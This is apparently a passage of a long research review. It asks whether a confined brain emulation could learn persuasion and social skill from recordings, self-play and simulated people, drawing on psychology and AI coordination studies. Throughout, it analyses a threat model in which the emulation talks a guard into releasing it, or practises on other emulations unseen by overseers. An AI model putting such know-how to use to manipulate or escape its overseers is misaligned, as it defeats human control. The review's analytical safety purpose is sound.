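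In Nicaragua, deaf children at special schools invented a new sign language over several decades. The first signers had few signs for thinking and believing, and later ones developed more. In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (2009), Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas used picture stories to test whether 18 signers understood false beliefs. The younger signers did better than the older ones, who had spent more years watching people, so watching had evidently not been enough. When tested again two years later, the older signers had learned more signs for mental states and understood false beliefs much better. They were adults by then, which suggests that people can gain this ability after childhood. But they were talking with other signers, so their progress doesn't show that anyone could gain it alone.

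Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, studied deaf adults who had never learned a shared sign language and communicated through gestures they had developed at home. These adults had watched other people all their lives, though they could not follow most of what was said, and watching had not taught them to understand false beliefs.

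An infant emulation that couldn't follow speech would be in a similar position, although its films would have sound. If it ever learned to follow the dialogue, it could learn a great deal about what people think from films, and even more from novels. Its prospects therefore depend heavily on whether it can learn a first language from recordings. An adult emulation would already have a language and would pass the false-belief test before studying any books or videos.

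Researchers are less sure whether people who learn language late catch up on subtler social skills. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study in which deaf young adults did worse than hearing ones on tests that included sarcasm and double bluffs. The review criticises the study because the participants probably took the tests in writing and the analysis included people who had failed the control questions.

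Engineers could avoid much of the problem by having people raise the infant emulation before it started studying. But they would have to run it at about ordinary speed for several years, and it would then begin its studies as a child who had learned to deal with people in the usual way.

### A simulated body

Having a body may matter as well as having company. In an experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963), pairs of kittens were raised in darkness except for sessions inside a drum with striped walls. One kitten walked round while a mechanism carried the other in a gondola, so that both saw nearly the same things but only one controlled its own movement. The walking kittens learned to stretch out their paws as they approached a surface and to avoid a steep drop. The carried kittens did not, but they caught up after two days of moving about freely in the light.

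An infant emulation watching a head-camera film would be much like the kitten in the gondola, because its view would change without it moving. Engineers could instead give it a simulated body in a simulated room, so that the view would shift when it turned its head and a cup would fall when it let go. Sight and movement are easier to provide than conversation, because no other person has to take part and the room can run as fast as the emulation does.

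A face might also help people feel emotions and recognise them in others. In 2022, the Many Smiles Collaboration, led by the psychologist Nicholas Coles, reported on 3,878 people in 19 countries who were asked to pose happy expressions. They felt somewhat happier when they copied a smiling photograph or moved particular facial muscles. The results were inconclusive when they held a pen in their teeth, which makes people smile without being told to. An emulation without a working face might feel slightly less emotion, but the effect is too small to suggest that it would feel none.

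People also seem able to recognise expressions they can't make. Kathleen Bogart and David Matsumoto (2010) compared 37 adults with Moebius syndrome, which paralyses the face from birth, with 37 other adults. Both groups recognised emotions in photographs about equally well. This is encouraging even for an infant emulation, because the people with the syndrome had never been able to copy a normal smile. But they had learned while living among people, and a posed photograph is easier to read than a customer hiding his annoyance.

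An adult emulation would still need a fairly complete body, even if it only read books and typed. Its brain would keep trying to control its breathing and would expect to feel its chest move. Without that signal, the emulation might feel it was suffocating. It would need simulated lungs, a heart, a gut and hormones, all sped up to match its brain. At a speed-up of 1,000, a heart that beats 70 times a minute would beat nearly 1,200 times per second of clock time. The emulation would also need eyes it could move across a page and hands for taking notes. To speak, it would need to hear its own voice and feel its mouth move, and to meet people on video it would need a face they didn't find disturbing.

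An emulated infant would need all of this, plus a growing body, touch, warmth, food and things to grab. Software could deliver milk on schedule, but to comfort a crying infant it would have to respond appropriately to the crying. It might manage simple responses. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development* describes experiments in which two-year-olds were more likely to continue a conversation with a toy robot when its replies were on topic. But an emulated infant raised by a responsive robot would no longer be learning only from recordings.

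Even with a perfect body, an adult emulation would find it strange to talk to someone while running at full speed, because a half-second wince would seem to last more than eight minutes. It could slow down to ordinary speed, but it would then lose its extra time to think. Or it could replay the wince as a short clip, work out what it meant, and plan its own voice and expression for the next half-second. The person scanned had never held a conversation that way, so the emulation would probably need practice even to use the social skills it started with.

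## Experiments on adults learning social skills

Adults in training experiments start roughly where an adult emulation would, with a language and decades of experience with other people. Psychologists have tested what these adults learn from watching, instruction and practice. The training usually lasts only minutes or hours. Most of it also includes some live practice, so few experiments come close to testing learning from books and videos alone.

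### Watching without practising

*Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018) reports six experiments with 2,225 people on what happens when someone watches a skill many times before trying it. In three of the experiments, people watched a short film of someone succeeding, either once or 20 times in a row, and then had one attempt at throwing a dart, doing the moonwalk in front of a camera, or tracing a maze on a trackpad that reversed their movements. The researchers also collected predictions, from a separate group in the darts experiment and from the participants themselves, before their attempt, in the other two.

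| | Predicted, 1 viewing | Predicted, 20 viewings | Actual, 1 viewing | Actual, 20 viewings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dart (0 to 100 points, 193 people) | 34.2 | 43.6 | 26.8 | 21.2 |
| Moonwalk (rated 1 to 10, 100 people) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Maze (0 to 100%, 270 people) | 56.4 | 67.8 | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Extra viewing raised people's expectations in all three cases but didn't reliably change what they could do. It may still have helped a little, since the results don't rule out a gain of five points at darts or seven at the maze.

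Films seem to cause this illusion more than books do. Kardas and O'Brien asked 1,003 people online to rate their chances of pulling a tablecloth out from under a set of dishes. People who had watched the trick 20 times rated their chances higher than people who had watched it once (3.9 against 3.1 on a seven-point scale), but people who read written instructions for a minute were no more confident than people who read them for five seconds. Handling the equipment reduced the illusion. Visitors to a Chicago museum watched a juggler 20 times, and some of them then held the juggling pins for a minute without throwing them. Their estimate of how much they had learned fell from 3.1 to 2.2 out of 7. The estimate hardly changed among visitors who instead wrote out how the juggler did it or read the pins' weight and dimensions. This suggests that taking careful notes may not keep an emulation from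 becoming overconfident.

However, participants in these experiments watched the same clip repeatedly, for no more than about three minutes in total, and the skills were unfamiliar movements. Kardas and O'Brien mention that people are better at mentally simulating actions they have performed before. An adult emulation has held many thousands of conversations, so it may be more like a trained dancer watching a new step than a beginner watching the moonwalk.

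If the illusion carries over to conversation, it could help the overseers, because an overconfident emulation might try its skills on a guard too early and fail visibly. The illusion might also make the emulation unpleasant to deal with. In follow-up experiments by Wald (2020), people who had watched a success 20 times judged someone else's failed attempt more harshly than people who had watched it once, and became less harsh after trying the skill themselves. An emulation that had just spent a subjective century watching great speeches might be impatient with ordinary people's fumbling, and they might notice.

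### Watching negotiators

The experiment that gives the most reason to think the emulation could succeed is about negotiation. *Learning Negotiation Skills* (Nadler, Thompson and Van Boven, 2003) compared four kinds of training with ordinary experience. Some people learned general principles, some found out what the other side had wanted, some compared cases to find what they had in common, and some watched skilled negotiators. Everyone negotiated before and after the training.

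The people who watched improved the most but were the worst at stating the principles that had helped them. By contrast, among those who compared cases, what people wrote about the task was a good predictor of how well they did. Nadler and colleagues concluded that the watchers had picked up tacit knowledge. This is some evidence against the sociologist Harry Collins's view that people acquire a group's unspoken understanding only by taking part.

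We should be careful not to infer too much from this. The watchers had already tried negotiating, so they probably knew which parts of the film to pay attention to. Exercises of this type also tend to have one large improvement to find. If a job candidate cares most about the starting date and the employer cares most about the salary, both do better by trading one for the other than by compromising on both. A film can teach this in a few minutes, and a second film on the same point might add little. Finally, the exercise rewards agreements that suit both sides, whereas a guard who releases a confined emulation may give up a great deal for nothing.

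The experiment also doesn't show that films teach more than textbooks, since the people who learned principles didn't do significantly worse than the watchers. *A Look into the Mind of the Negotiator* (Van Boven and Thompson, 2003) does give a reason to doubt textbooks. It found that people trained by experience were more likely than people trained by instruction to understand a negotiation in a similar way to those who had reached the best possible agreements.

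### Courses that add practice

Companies often teach social skills through behaviour modelling. According to QIC-WD's *Behavior Modeling Training*, a summary for child welfare agencies, trainers describe what to do, show people doing it, let the trainees practise, give them feedback, and help them use the skill at work. An emulation with only books and videos would get only the first two steps.

In 2005, Paul Taylor, Darlene Russ-Eft and Daniel Chan combined 117 studies of this training, with more than 4,200 participants. Aguinis and Kraiger (2009) report in *Benefits of Training and Development for Individuals and Teams, Organizations, and Society* that the largest effects were on knowledge, including knowledge of how to carry out the skill, at about one standard deviation. The average effect on behaviour at work was 0.27 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee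 scored higher than about 84% of untrained people on knowledge, but only 61% on behaviour at work.

Some of that gap is unrelated to learning, since a trainee may go back to a manager who prefers the old way. But the trainees had practised and received feedback, and they still didn't use much of what they knew. An emulation that could pass any written test on persuasion might have a similar or larger gap.

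It is less clear that social skills are especially hard to teach. ScienceForWork's *Training*, a summary of the same meta-analysis, reports that behaviour modelling worked better for technology skills than for social ones, perhaps because social situations vary more. But Aguinis and Kraiger describe a broader meta-analysis of workplace training that drew on 165 sources. It found an average effect of 0.62 on job behaviour and performance, and the best programmes combined thinking skills with interpersonal ones.

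Charisma may be partly teachable. In an experiment that Aguinis and Kraiger describe, 41 business students received no training, training in presentation skills, or training in charismatic influence, which covered setting out a vision, telling stories, and using metaphors. Another university's students, 102 in all, watched recordings of their presentations, and the results gave some evidence that the charisma training had worked. In another experiment they describe, 30 life insurance salespeople took a self-management course taught through lectures, discussions and case studies. Their sales rose, and the improvement lasted a year. Most of that material could be written down or recorded, but the salespeople went straight back to selling, so we can't tell how much the lectures would have helped someone with no customers to practice on.

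Research on training design also gives some support to learning from a well-chosen library. QIC-WD reports that trainees use interpersonal skills more at work if they have seen both good and bad examples, although the bad examples make the rules harder to learn. Rules about what to aim for are more useful than scripts, because a script suits only one situation. Engineers could therefore include in the library many accounts and videos of dinner parties and sales calls that go badly, and textbooks that explain what went wrong.

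### When experience produces expertise

Kahneman and Klein argue in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that intuitive expertise requires valid cues to what will happen and long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler give nearly the same conditions in *Expertise in Decision Making*.

Kahneman and Klein also warned that people's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right. One of their examples is an early twentieth-century doctor who was famous for spotting typhoid before patients had any symptoms. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he was predicting, and the prompt feedback seemed to confirm his skill every time.

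People get better feedback on some social skills than on others. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman observes that psychotherapists see at once how a patient reacts to a remark, so they can learn which words calm an angry person. But they seldom find out which general approach would have served that patient best over several years. A library could give an emulation the long-term results of thousands of treatments, but not reactions to its own remarks.

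The emulation can get quick feedback on how well it reads people by predicting what someone in a film will do next, as Sotala proposed. It also doesn't have to rely on intuition, and Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply only to intuition. The psychologist Paul Meehl and others showed that simple formulas often beat expert judgement, and Jason Collins, in *Expertise*, points out that most of the fields where this happened lacked either valid cues or good feedback. Few people can work through a formula during a conversation, but an emulation with 17 minutes of thinking time for every second could do so before each reply, provided somebody had recorded enough cases for it to build the formula.

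### Years of practice and years of work

*Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined 88 studies of how performance relates to deliberate practice, which it defined as structured activity intended to improve a skill. Deliberate practice accounted for about a quarter of the variation in performance in games such as chess and about a fifth in music and sport, but only around 1% in professions.

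Explaining 1% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.1. On this basis, someone whose hours of practice were one standard deviation above average would be only a tenth of a standard deviation better at the job. The estimate for professions comes from few studies, and practice is harder to define for an office worker than for a violinist. K. Anders Ericsson, whose research made deliberate practice famous, objected that many of the studies counted activities that weren't deliberate practice. The result also concerns only differences between people. If every surgeon had practised for 10,000 hours, practice would explain none of the variation among surgeons, even though they all needed it to become competent.

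Studies that follow the same people over time are more useful here. *Do Psychotherapists Improve with Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) followed 170 therapists, who treated 6,591 patients, for about five years on average and in some cases for nearly 18. On average, patients' results got very slightly worse as the therapists gained experience, although some therapists improved.

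These therapists spent their careers talking privately with people whose reactions they could see, yet all that conversation helped them little. Anyone who thinks the emulation would lack only conversation has to explain this. Perhaps the therapists had learned most of what they could during training, or perhaps a patient's polite nod is poor feedback on whether the treatment is working.

A companion study supports the second explanation. *Creating a Climate for Therapist Improvement* (Goldberg, Babins-Wagner and colleagues, 2016) studied a Canadian agency that tracked its patients' progress, showed therapists the data, and encouraged them to work on their weaknesses. Over seven years, 153 therapists treated 5,128 patients, and the therapists' results improved by about 0.03 standard deviations a year. There was no comparison group, so this slow improvement may have come from something else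 the agency did in those years rather than from the tracking and feedback.

An emulation that spent subjective centuries in a library could check its guesses about the people in films, and learn from published records which treatments or sales methods had worked. But it would get no feedback on its own manner of speaking. If it slipped into a slightly condescending tone while rehearsing conversations in its head, it could go on practicing that tone for 300 years without seeing anyone react badly to it.

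### Imagining and asking

Rehearsal depends on guessing how other people see things, and people's guesses are often poor. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether imagining oneself in another person's place helps one judge that person more accurately. Participants tried to read emotions from photographs of eyes, tell real smiles from fake ones, spot lies, and predict the preferences of strangers or their own partners. Telling them to take the other person's perspective didn't improve their accuracy overall and, if anything, slightly reduced it, though it sometimes made them more confident.

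In the last experiment, some people could ask their partners about their opinions before predicting them. This unsurprisingly improved accuracy, since the partners had more or less told them the answers, but it fits the earlier example of the guard who responds either to fairness or to pity. The experiments are only a rough guide to what centuries of thought could do, because a short instruction to take someone's perspective may add little to what people already do.

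Feedback can make people better at reading strangers, even when it doesn't come from a live conversation. Marangoni, Garcia and colleagues (1995) had students watch films of clients talking to a therapist and guess what the clients were thinking. The clients had gone through the films beforehand and written down their actual thoughts. Students who saw some of these answers along the way became more accurate than students who didn't. Blanch-Hartigan, Andrzejewski and Hill (2012) combined many studies of training in reading people and found that practice with feedback worked better than instruction alone.

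Engineers could film thousands of people, ask each of them afterwards what they had been thinking, and let the emulation guess before it sees the answer. These recordings would probably be the best use of space in the library. No human has ever had more than a few hours of such training.

Skill at detecting lies might not transfer well to new people. Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined studies with more than 24,000 participants and found that people could tell lies from truths only 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Zuckerman, Koestner and Alton (1984) gave people feedback as they judged recordings of someone who was sometimes lying. The participants got better at spotting that person's lies, but not other people's. If the signs of lying mostly differ from one person to the next, the emulation would have to learn a guard's signs from the guard. However, the participants saw only a few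 liars, and feedback on thousands might reveal signs that many liars share.

### Subjective decades alone

The emulation would also study alone for far longer than any of these experiments lasted, and its existing social skills might get worse, because people usually lose skills they don't use. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined studies of people who had learned a task and then stopped doing it, and found that performance fell by more than a standard deviation after a year. But most of those people had only recently learned the task. Someone who has talked to people every day for 40 years would presumably forget more slowly, and an emulation that watched films and rehearsed replies would be using part of the skill all the time.

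The closest human case may be Christopher Knight, who lived alone in the woods of Maine for 27 years until the police caught him stealing food in 2013. In that time he spoke to almost nobody, but he read many stolen books and listened to the radio. The journalist Michael Finkel, who visited him in jail, wrote that Knight could talk intelligently and sometimes wittily, but avoided eye contact and found that faces held too much information. An emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human brain would experience 27 years alone in about ten days.

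Knight was not studying how to deal with people, and he had chosen to leave them at 20, so he may already have found company difficult. Beatriz Flamini, a Spanish climber, spent about 500 days in a cave with some 60 books and came out in 2023 joking with reporters. She was a healthy volunteer with a planned end date. Nobody measured either person's social skills before and after their isolation.

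Research on solitary confinement covers many more people, but it is hard to interpret. The psychologist Craig Haney has described prisoners who became anxious around others after years in isolation and avoided company even when they could have it. A study of about 250 men in Colorado found no general decline in mental health over a year, but critics replied that men in the comparison groups had spent time in isolation too. Prisons often isolate people who are already violent or mentally ill, and hold them in harsh conditions that an emulation's hosts could avoid.

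Polar stations are even less like the thought experiment because their crews live together and see too much of the same few colleagues. Stahn and colleagues (2019) scanned nine people before and after 14 months at a German station in Antarctica and found that part of the hippocampus, which is important for memory, had shrunk by about 7%. Monotony, darkness and missing their families could all have contributed. If monotonous surroundings were the cause, an emulation might become a worse learner as well as a lonelier one, unless the engineers gave it more varied surroundings.

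### From hours to centuries

Nobody has trained an adult in social skills for 100 years, so any forecast must extrapolate far beyond the data. Suppose ten hours of study improves a median person's persuasive skill by 0.27 standard deviations, the effect of behaviour-modelling courses on how people act at work. That is generous, since those courses included practice. Suppose also that each doubling of study time adds another 0.1 standard deviations. A thousand subjective years of study without a break is nearly 20 further doublings, for a total gain of about 2.2 standard deviations. The emulation would then be more persuasive than almost 99 people in 100, but matching the best of eight billion would take a gain of roughly six.

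If each doubling adds 0.3 instead, the total is about 6.2, roughly equal to the best living persuader. An experiment that gave one group 10 hours of films and another group 20 hours could distinguish these two rates with about 400 people in each group. But it would measure the rate for only one doubling, and the forecast requires the same rate to hold for 20 doublings in a row.

Extrapolating the trends in a straight line gives even less plausible answers. The therapists at the Canadian agency improved by 0.03 standard deviations a year, which would come to 30 standard deviations after 1,000 years, while the slight decline among the other therapists would eventually make them harmful. Neither will happen, because people run out of easy improvements and stop getting worse. The therapists' careers are the longest available record of adults working at a social skill while researchers measured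 their results, and the longest of them covers less than 18 years. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that much time within a week.

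## Experiments with substitutes for live practice

Suppose the engineers still forbid the emulation to talk to people, but now let it practise on copies of itself, on people it imagines, or on computer models of people built from recordings. AI researchers have trained software in similar ways, and in several experiments they then tested it with real people.

### Why self-play works at Go

Self-play is training in which a system practises against or alongside copies of itself. AlphaGo Zero could learn this way without human games because a computer can be programmed with all the rules of Go. The rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, so the computer can score every practice game correctly. The opponent is also always about as good as the learner, so it keeps finding new weaknesses to exploit.

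It also helps that one Go player's gain is the other's loss. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why with two small games. In the competitive game, an agent (software that chooses its own actions) picks an option worth 3 points against the best reply, and gets 7 if the human replies badly. In the cooperative game, where both players get the same score, the agent picks an option that earns 8 points if the human makes the matching move but only 1, the worst result in the game, if the human makes the other move. Planning for a perfect player is therefore safe when an opponent might make mistakes, but risky when a partner might.

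Cooperative self-play may also stop producing new experience. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that once two copies have found an arrangement that works, neither gains by trying another on its own.

When the emulation tries a plea on a copy of itself, the copy, rather than a rule, decides whether the plea worked. The emulation therefore learns what persuades the person whose brain was scanned. A conversation with a stranger is also partly cooperative, even when the two want opposite things, because the stranger has to catch hints, recognise jokes, and understand that a pause is an invitation to speak.

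### The cooking game

Carroll and colleagues tested their idea in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait, and deliver the soup, which earns 20 points for both. Some agents learned by self-play, and others learned in a small population of agents. A third kind practised with a model of human play built from about eight recorded games in each kitchen.

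Sixty people then each played in five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents that had practised with the human model scored significantly higher overall than the other two types. In some kitchens, they and their human partners outscored pairs of humans. So a fairly crude model built from recordings was a better practice partner for an agent than a skilled copy of itself.

The self-play agents failed in one kitchen because they used only the top pot. An agent would stand waiting for soup there while the human filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually allowed for movement in only one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a later user study in the same kitchen, in which the self-play convention was a good fit for only half of the situations where conventions differed.

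People partly made up for these faults by learning to work around the agents. But Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games from the analysis, many because the human had mainly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what it would do. With those games included, the lead over the self-play agents fell just short of statistical significance. A guard who knows he is talking to an emulation might well test it the same way.

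Copies can also share a goal that a stranger doesn't have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the quickest way to score, so agents trained to score points make only onion soup. If a human partner dislikes onions and starts making tomato soup, the agent spoils it.

Carroll and colleagues suspected that self-play might do better if agents trained in many different kitchens. Jha and colleagues tried this with a program that can generate about 10<sup>17</sup> of them, then tested the resulting agents with 80 people in two kitchens new to the agents. These agents outscored ordinary self-play agents trained in those two kitchens, but scored below the best method designed for a single kitchen. People also gave them the highest ratings as partners, and they collided with people least often. Thus self-play doesn't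 always fail with humans, and varied situations can teach habits, such as getting out of the way, that work with nearly anyone.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the partners as well as the kitchens. The learner practiced with six separately trained agents, each saved at an early, middle and late stage of training so that some partners were clumsy. It also had to predict what would happen next, which required anticipating its partner. When playing with 73 people, it scored significantly higher than all the earlier methods in the comparison. Zhang and colleagues note that the variety of partners and kitchens still limits how well the method works.

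The emulation could use the same method by rehearsing in thousands of imagined offices, homes and interrogation rooms, with copies of itself at different stages of study. But the game calculated a shared score for the cooking agents, and they had only six possible actions. In a rehearsed interrogation, the copies would again have only their own judgment of what worked.

### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

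Diplomacy is a board game about controlling Europe, in which players must usually form alliances to make progress. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play alone, on a version of the game in which players can't talk and have to show their intentions through their moves.

In a two-player variant, DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. Its average score, adjusted for luck, was 78%, where 50% would be even. The full game has seven players, so an even score is about 14.3%. In their tests of the full game, Bakhtin and colleagues put one program among six copies of another. SearchBot and the weaker DipNet both learned from human games, so they stand in for human players.

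| One agent | Six copies of | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| Agent that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

A single DORA scored below average among SearchBots, and a single SearchBot was almost helpless among DORAs. A DORA also did poorly among DORAs from a different training run. Bakhtin and colleagues think each run settled on its own conventions. One unit can support another's attack, but the support counts only if it matches the attack exactly, and all players reveal their orders at the same moment. Players therefore need to expect the same plan, even though several plans may be equally good.

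Self-play can't show which plan humans expect, because any workable plan succeeds among copies that share it. Suppose a conversation has five points at which people rely on a convention, and four conventions would work equally well at each. Two copies would agree at all five points, but an outsider who picked conventions at random would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching the local ones at all five.

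An adult emulation doesn't start at random, so it is more like the agent that began with human games, which did far better than SearchBot. That agent got its best results when the researchers stopped its training early and kept it considering only moves that the human-trained model suggested. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a related method that penalises an agent for straying too far from a model of human play. With this penalty, an agent can be much stronger than an imitator and predict human moves at least as well.

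The engineers could do something similar by checking the emulation's rehearsed conversations against films of real ones. Without such a check, a group of copies that talked only to each other for 300 subjective years might drift into a private dialect, with jokes and courtesies that nobody else understood. Infant emulations would start without any human conventions. They might invent a good language that no guard would speak, much as deaf children in Nicaragua invented a language of their own.

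Cicero, which Meta's researchers described in *Science* in 2022, played the version of Diplomacy in which players negotiate by typing messages. It learned its language from human games, and its planning combined self-play with a bias towards human-like moves. In 40 online games against 82 people, its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game.

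Cicero's success at Diplomacy is good evidence that human records and simulated practice can together produce a strong player among strangers. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, since a player can win at Diplomacy by planning better moves. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen more games between Cicero and people, and concluded that it outplayed them through strategy but was poor at deception and persuasion.

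### Bargaining in words

Negotiation is closer than cooking to the emulation's task. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had the language model GPT-3.5 bargain with itself over books, hats and balls. Each player had private values for the items, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. After each round of 500 games, the researchers trained the model further on the conversations with above-average scores. They ran up to ten rounds and also tested the model with people.

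The model's average score with people rose from 0.8 to 4.9 out of 10 when each player kept its own points, and from 4.6 to 11.6 out of 19 when both players received their combined points. What the model learned from self-play in language therefore transferred to human partners, which counts against the view that such practice is useless for cooperation.

However, the model improved mainly by learning to finish the game. At first it often invented items or contradicted its own offers, and when each side kept its own points, only 13% of its games with people ended in a deal. Training raised this to 77%. Further training made practically no difference to the model's score in games that ended in a deal. About half of all its games with people still ended with no deal, or with one that could have been better for one side without being worse for the other.

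An adult emulation already knows how to finish a negotiation, so a closer comparison is a model that Liao and colleagues first trained on 300 human conversations from the same game. That model scored 4.8 with people before self-play, 5.7 after two rounds of it, and 5.5 after the third. The gain is small, though a more sophisticated training method might have produced a larger one from the same practice.

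The results were worst when each player's score was its own points minus the other's. The model learned to reach agreements with itself but did not improve against GPT-4, a stronger model. In early trials, it routinely failed to reach agreements with people. This version of the game may be the closest to a request to be let out, if the guard has nothing to gain by agreeing.

Liao and colleagues suggest that self-play may have worked as well as it did because a language model has learned from the writing of many people. It can play different characters, so bargaining with itself may resemble practice with a varied group. Copies of one person would offer much less variety.

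### Predicting people from records

Engineers might get more variety by building simulated people from interviews and other records. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then gave a language model each transcript so that it could answer questions as that person. The simulations matched the real people's answers to about 69% of the questions in a long social survey. When the real people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time, so the simulations were about 85% as accurate as the people were at reproducing their own answers. Simulations given only basic demographic facts scored about 71% instead of 85%, which suggests that much of the accuracy came from knowing those facts.

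Language models can also predict what will change opinions on average. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments on national samples of Americans. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects, and were about as accurate for experiments still unpublished when its training ended. The predictions were considerably less accurate for a separate set of very large studies that compared many ways to change people's attitudes or behaviour.

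Predicting how one person will respond is much harder. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) built simulations of real people from their answers to hundreds of earlier questions, then compared the simulations' responses with the people's in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's response and their simulation's was only about 0.2, and the simulations' responses varied less than the people's.

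If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.85 is enough to identify the larger of two effects about 82% of the time. A correlation of 0.2 is enough to identify which of two people will score higher about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. An emulation that practised on simulated people might therefore learn which arguments tend to work on the public but still know little about a particular guard. That might be enough to win votes, but perhaps not to persuade the guard, who may be the only person a confined system can talk to.

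None of these tests involved a long conversation in which each remark depended on the last. *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation* (Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues, 2024) came closer by simulating an election in a fictitious town whose residents were language models posting on a social network. In some runs, an agent, Glenn, tried to win votes for his candidate through disinformation. In a town of 20 agents, the rival's lead shrank faster than it had without Glenn, but in a town of 100 he made little difference.

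The researchers did not compare their simulated voters with real ones, and they warn against treating such simulations as perfect reflections of reality. The agents' early preference for the more left-leaning candidate may have come from a bias in the language model. A persuader who practised on these agents would learn to allow for that bias whether or not real voters shared it.

Long practice against a flawed model can make its flaws matter more. After DORA had beaten top human players at two-player Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues trained another agent solely to defeat it, and that agent won about 90% of its games. It had found weaknesses that strong human players had evidently not exploited. An emulation that spent centuries learning to persuade a simulated guard would probably also find weaknesses in the simulation that the real guard might not share.

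### One brain as a model of everybody

Unlike the game-playing agents, the emulation has a human brain. A copy of it will get bored when a story drags on, resent an insult and notice a clumsy compliment, much as a stranger would. For reactions that nearly everyone shares, a copy is probably a better test audience than any model built from records. It should also be better than an imagined listener, whose replies the emulation has to invent. In the experiments by Eyal and colleagues, people became no more accurate when told to imagine another person's point of view.

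Engineers could save a copy of the emulation before a conversation and restore it afterwards, so that the emulation could try a different pitch on exactly the same listener, whereas a live customer would remember the first pitch. They could also use copies from the day of the scan, which had read none of the books and so wouldn't recognise the techniques. The emulation could then find out directly whether flattery had lost it a sale, at least with a customer just like the person who was scanned.

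The copies playing the customer all come from one scanned person, so they react in much the same way. Suppose three people in ten give in when someone makes them feel guilty, and the scanned person is one of them. Guilt will work on nearly every copy, and the emulation may conclude that it works on nearly everyone.

Extra copies hardly help. *n* listeners whose reactions have a correlation of *r* with each other provide about as much information about the average person as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) unrelated people. With a correlation of 0.9, 1,000 copies provide as much information as about 1.1 unrelated people. If the engineers gave the copies different enough experiences to lower the correlation to 0.5, they would provide as much as about two.

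An adult can correct for some of this narrowness. He has known hundreds of people who were moved by things that did not move him, and his library describes thousands more. He can discount a copy's reaction when he knows it is peculiar to him. He is less likely to discount a reaction he has always assumed is universal, and practice with copies would mislead him most in those cases.

Scanning other people would be a more thorough solution. A hundred emulated strangers could talk to the emulation at its own speed, and their reactions would vary as much as those of any hundred people. This would be live practice in less clock time, so success would no longer show what one mind could learn from recordings and copies of itself. It would still matter a great deal for safety, because overseers who had forbidden contact with the outside world might not realise that the emulation could practise on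 a second emulation.

### The cost of live practice

If the emulation has to practise with ordinary people, its speed-up mostly stops helping. At 1,000 times human speed, it would wait 83 subjective minutes for someone who takes five seconds to answer. Ten thousand hours of conversation would last over 1,100 subjective years if it ran at full speed throughout. The engineers could slow it down or pause it while the other person spoke, but the conversations would still take 10,000 hours of human time, which is nearly three and a half years of talking to one partner for eight hours every day.

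Money is a smaller obstacle. Zhang and colleagues paid participants an average of $19.46 an hour, and at that rate 10,000 hours would cost about $195,000. A company that could afford to emulate a brain could afford this. But the practice would be hard to hide from overseers if it took years or involved hundreds of people.

Even simulated people may be too slow to practice with. Puelma Touzel and colleagues needed up to two and a half hours to simulate a day in their town of 20 agents, about ten times as fast as real life. At that pace, an emulation running 1,000 times faster than real time would wait about 52 subjective hours for each half-hour of town life. Faster computers would shorten the wait, and they may well exist by the time anyone can run an emulation.

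A thousand copies of the emulation could each talk to a different person for ten hours and finish the same evening, but each would have only ten hours of practice. Software agents avoid this problem because their experience can all go into one network. Zhang and colleagues ran 4,096 kitchens at once this way. Nobody knows how to combine what 1,000 separately changed brains have learned, and averaging the strengths of their synapses might produce a confused person.

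Each copy could write a report on what it had learned, and one copy could read them all. This would work well for facts. If each copy tried two pitches in random order and recorded the sales, the pooled results would be as useful as those of any large trial. A sense of when to stop talking is harder to put in a report, and the reader would still have to learn to use it. The engineers could instead keep whichever copy had become most persuasive and delete the others, but even that copy would have had only ten hours with people.

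## Evidence from language models trained on human records

AI companies have run something like this thought experiment on language models, though nobody can run it on a human brain yet. They first train a network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of books, web pages and conversations.

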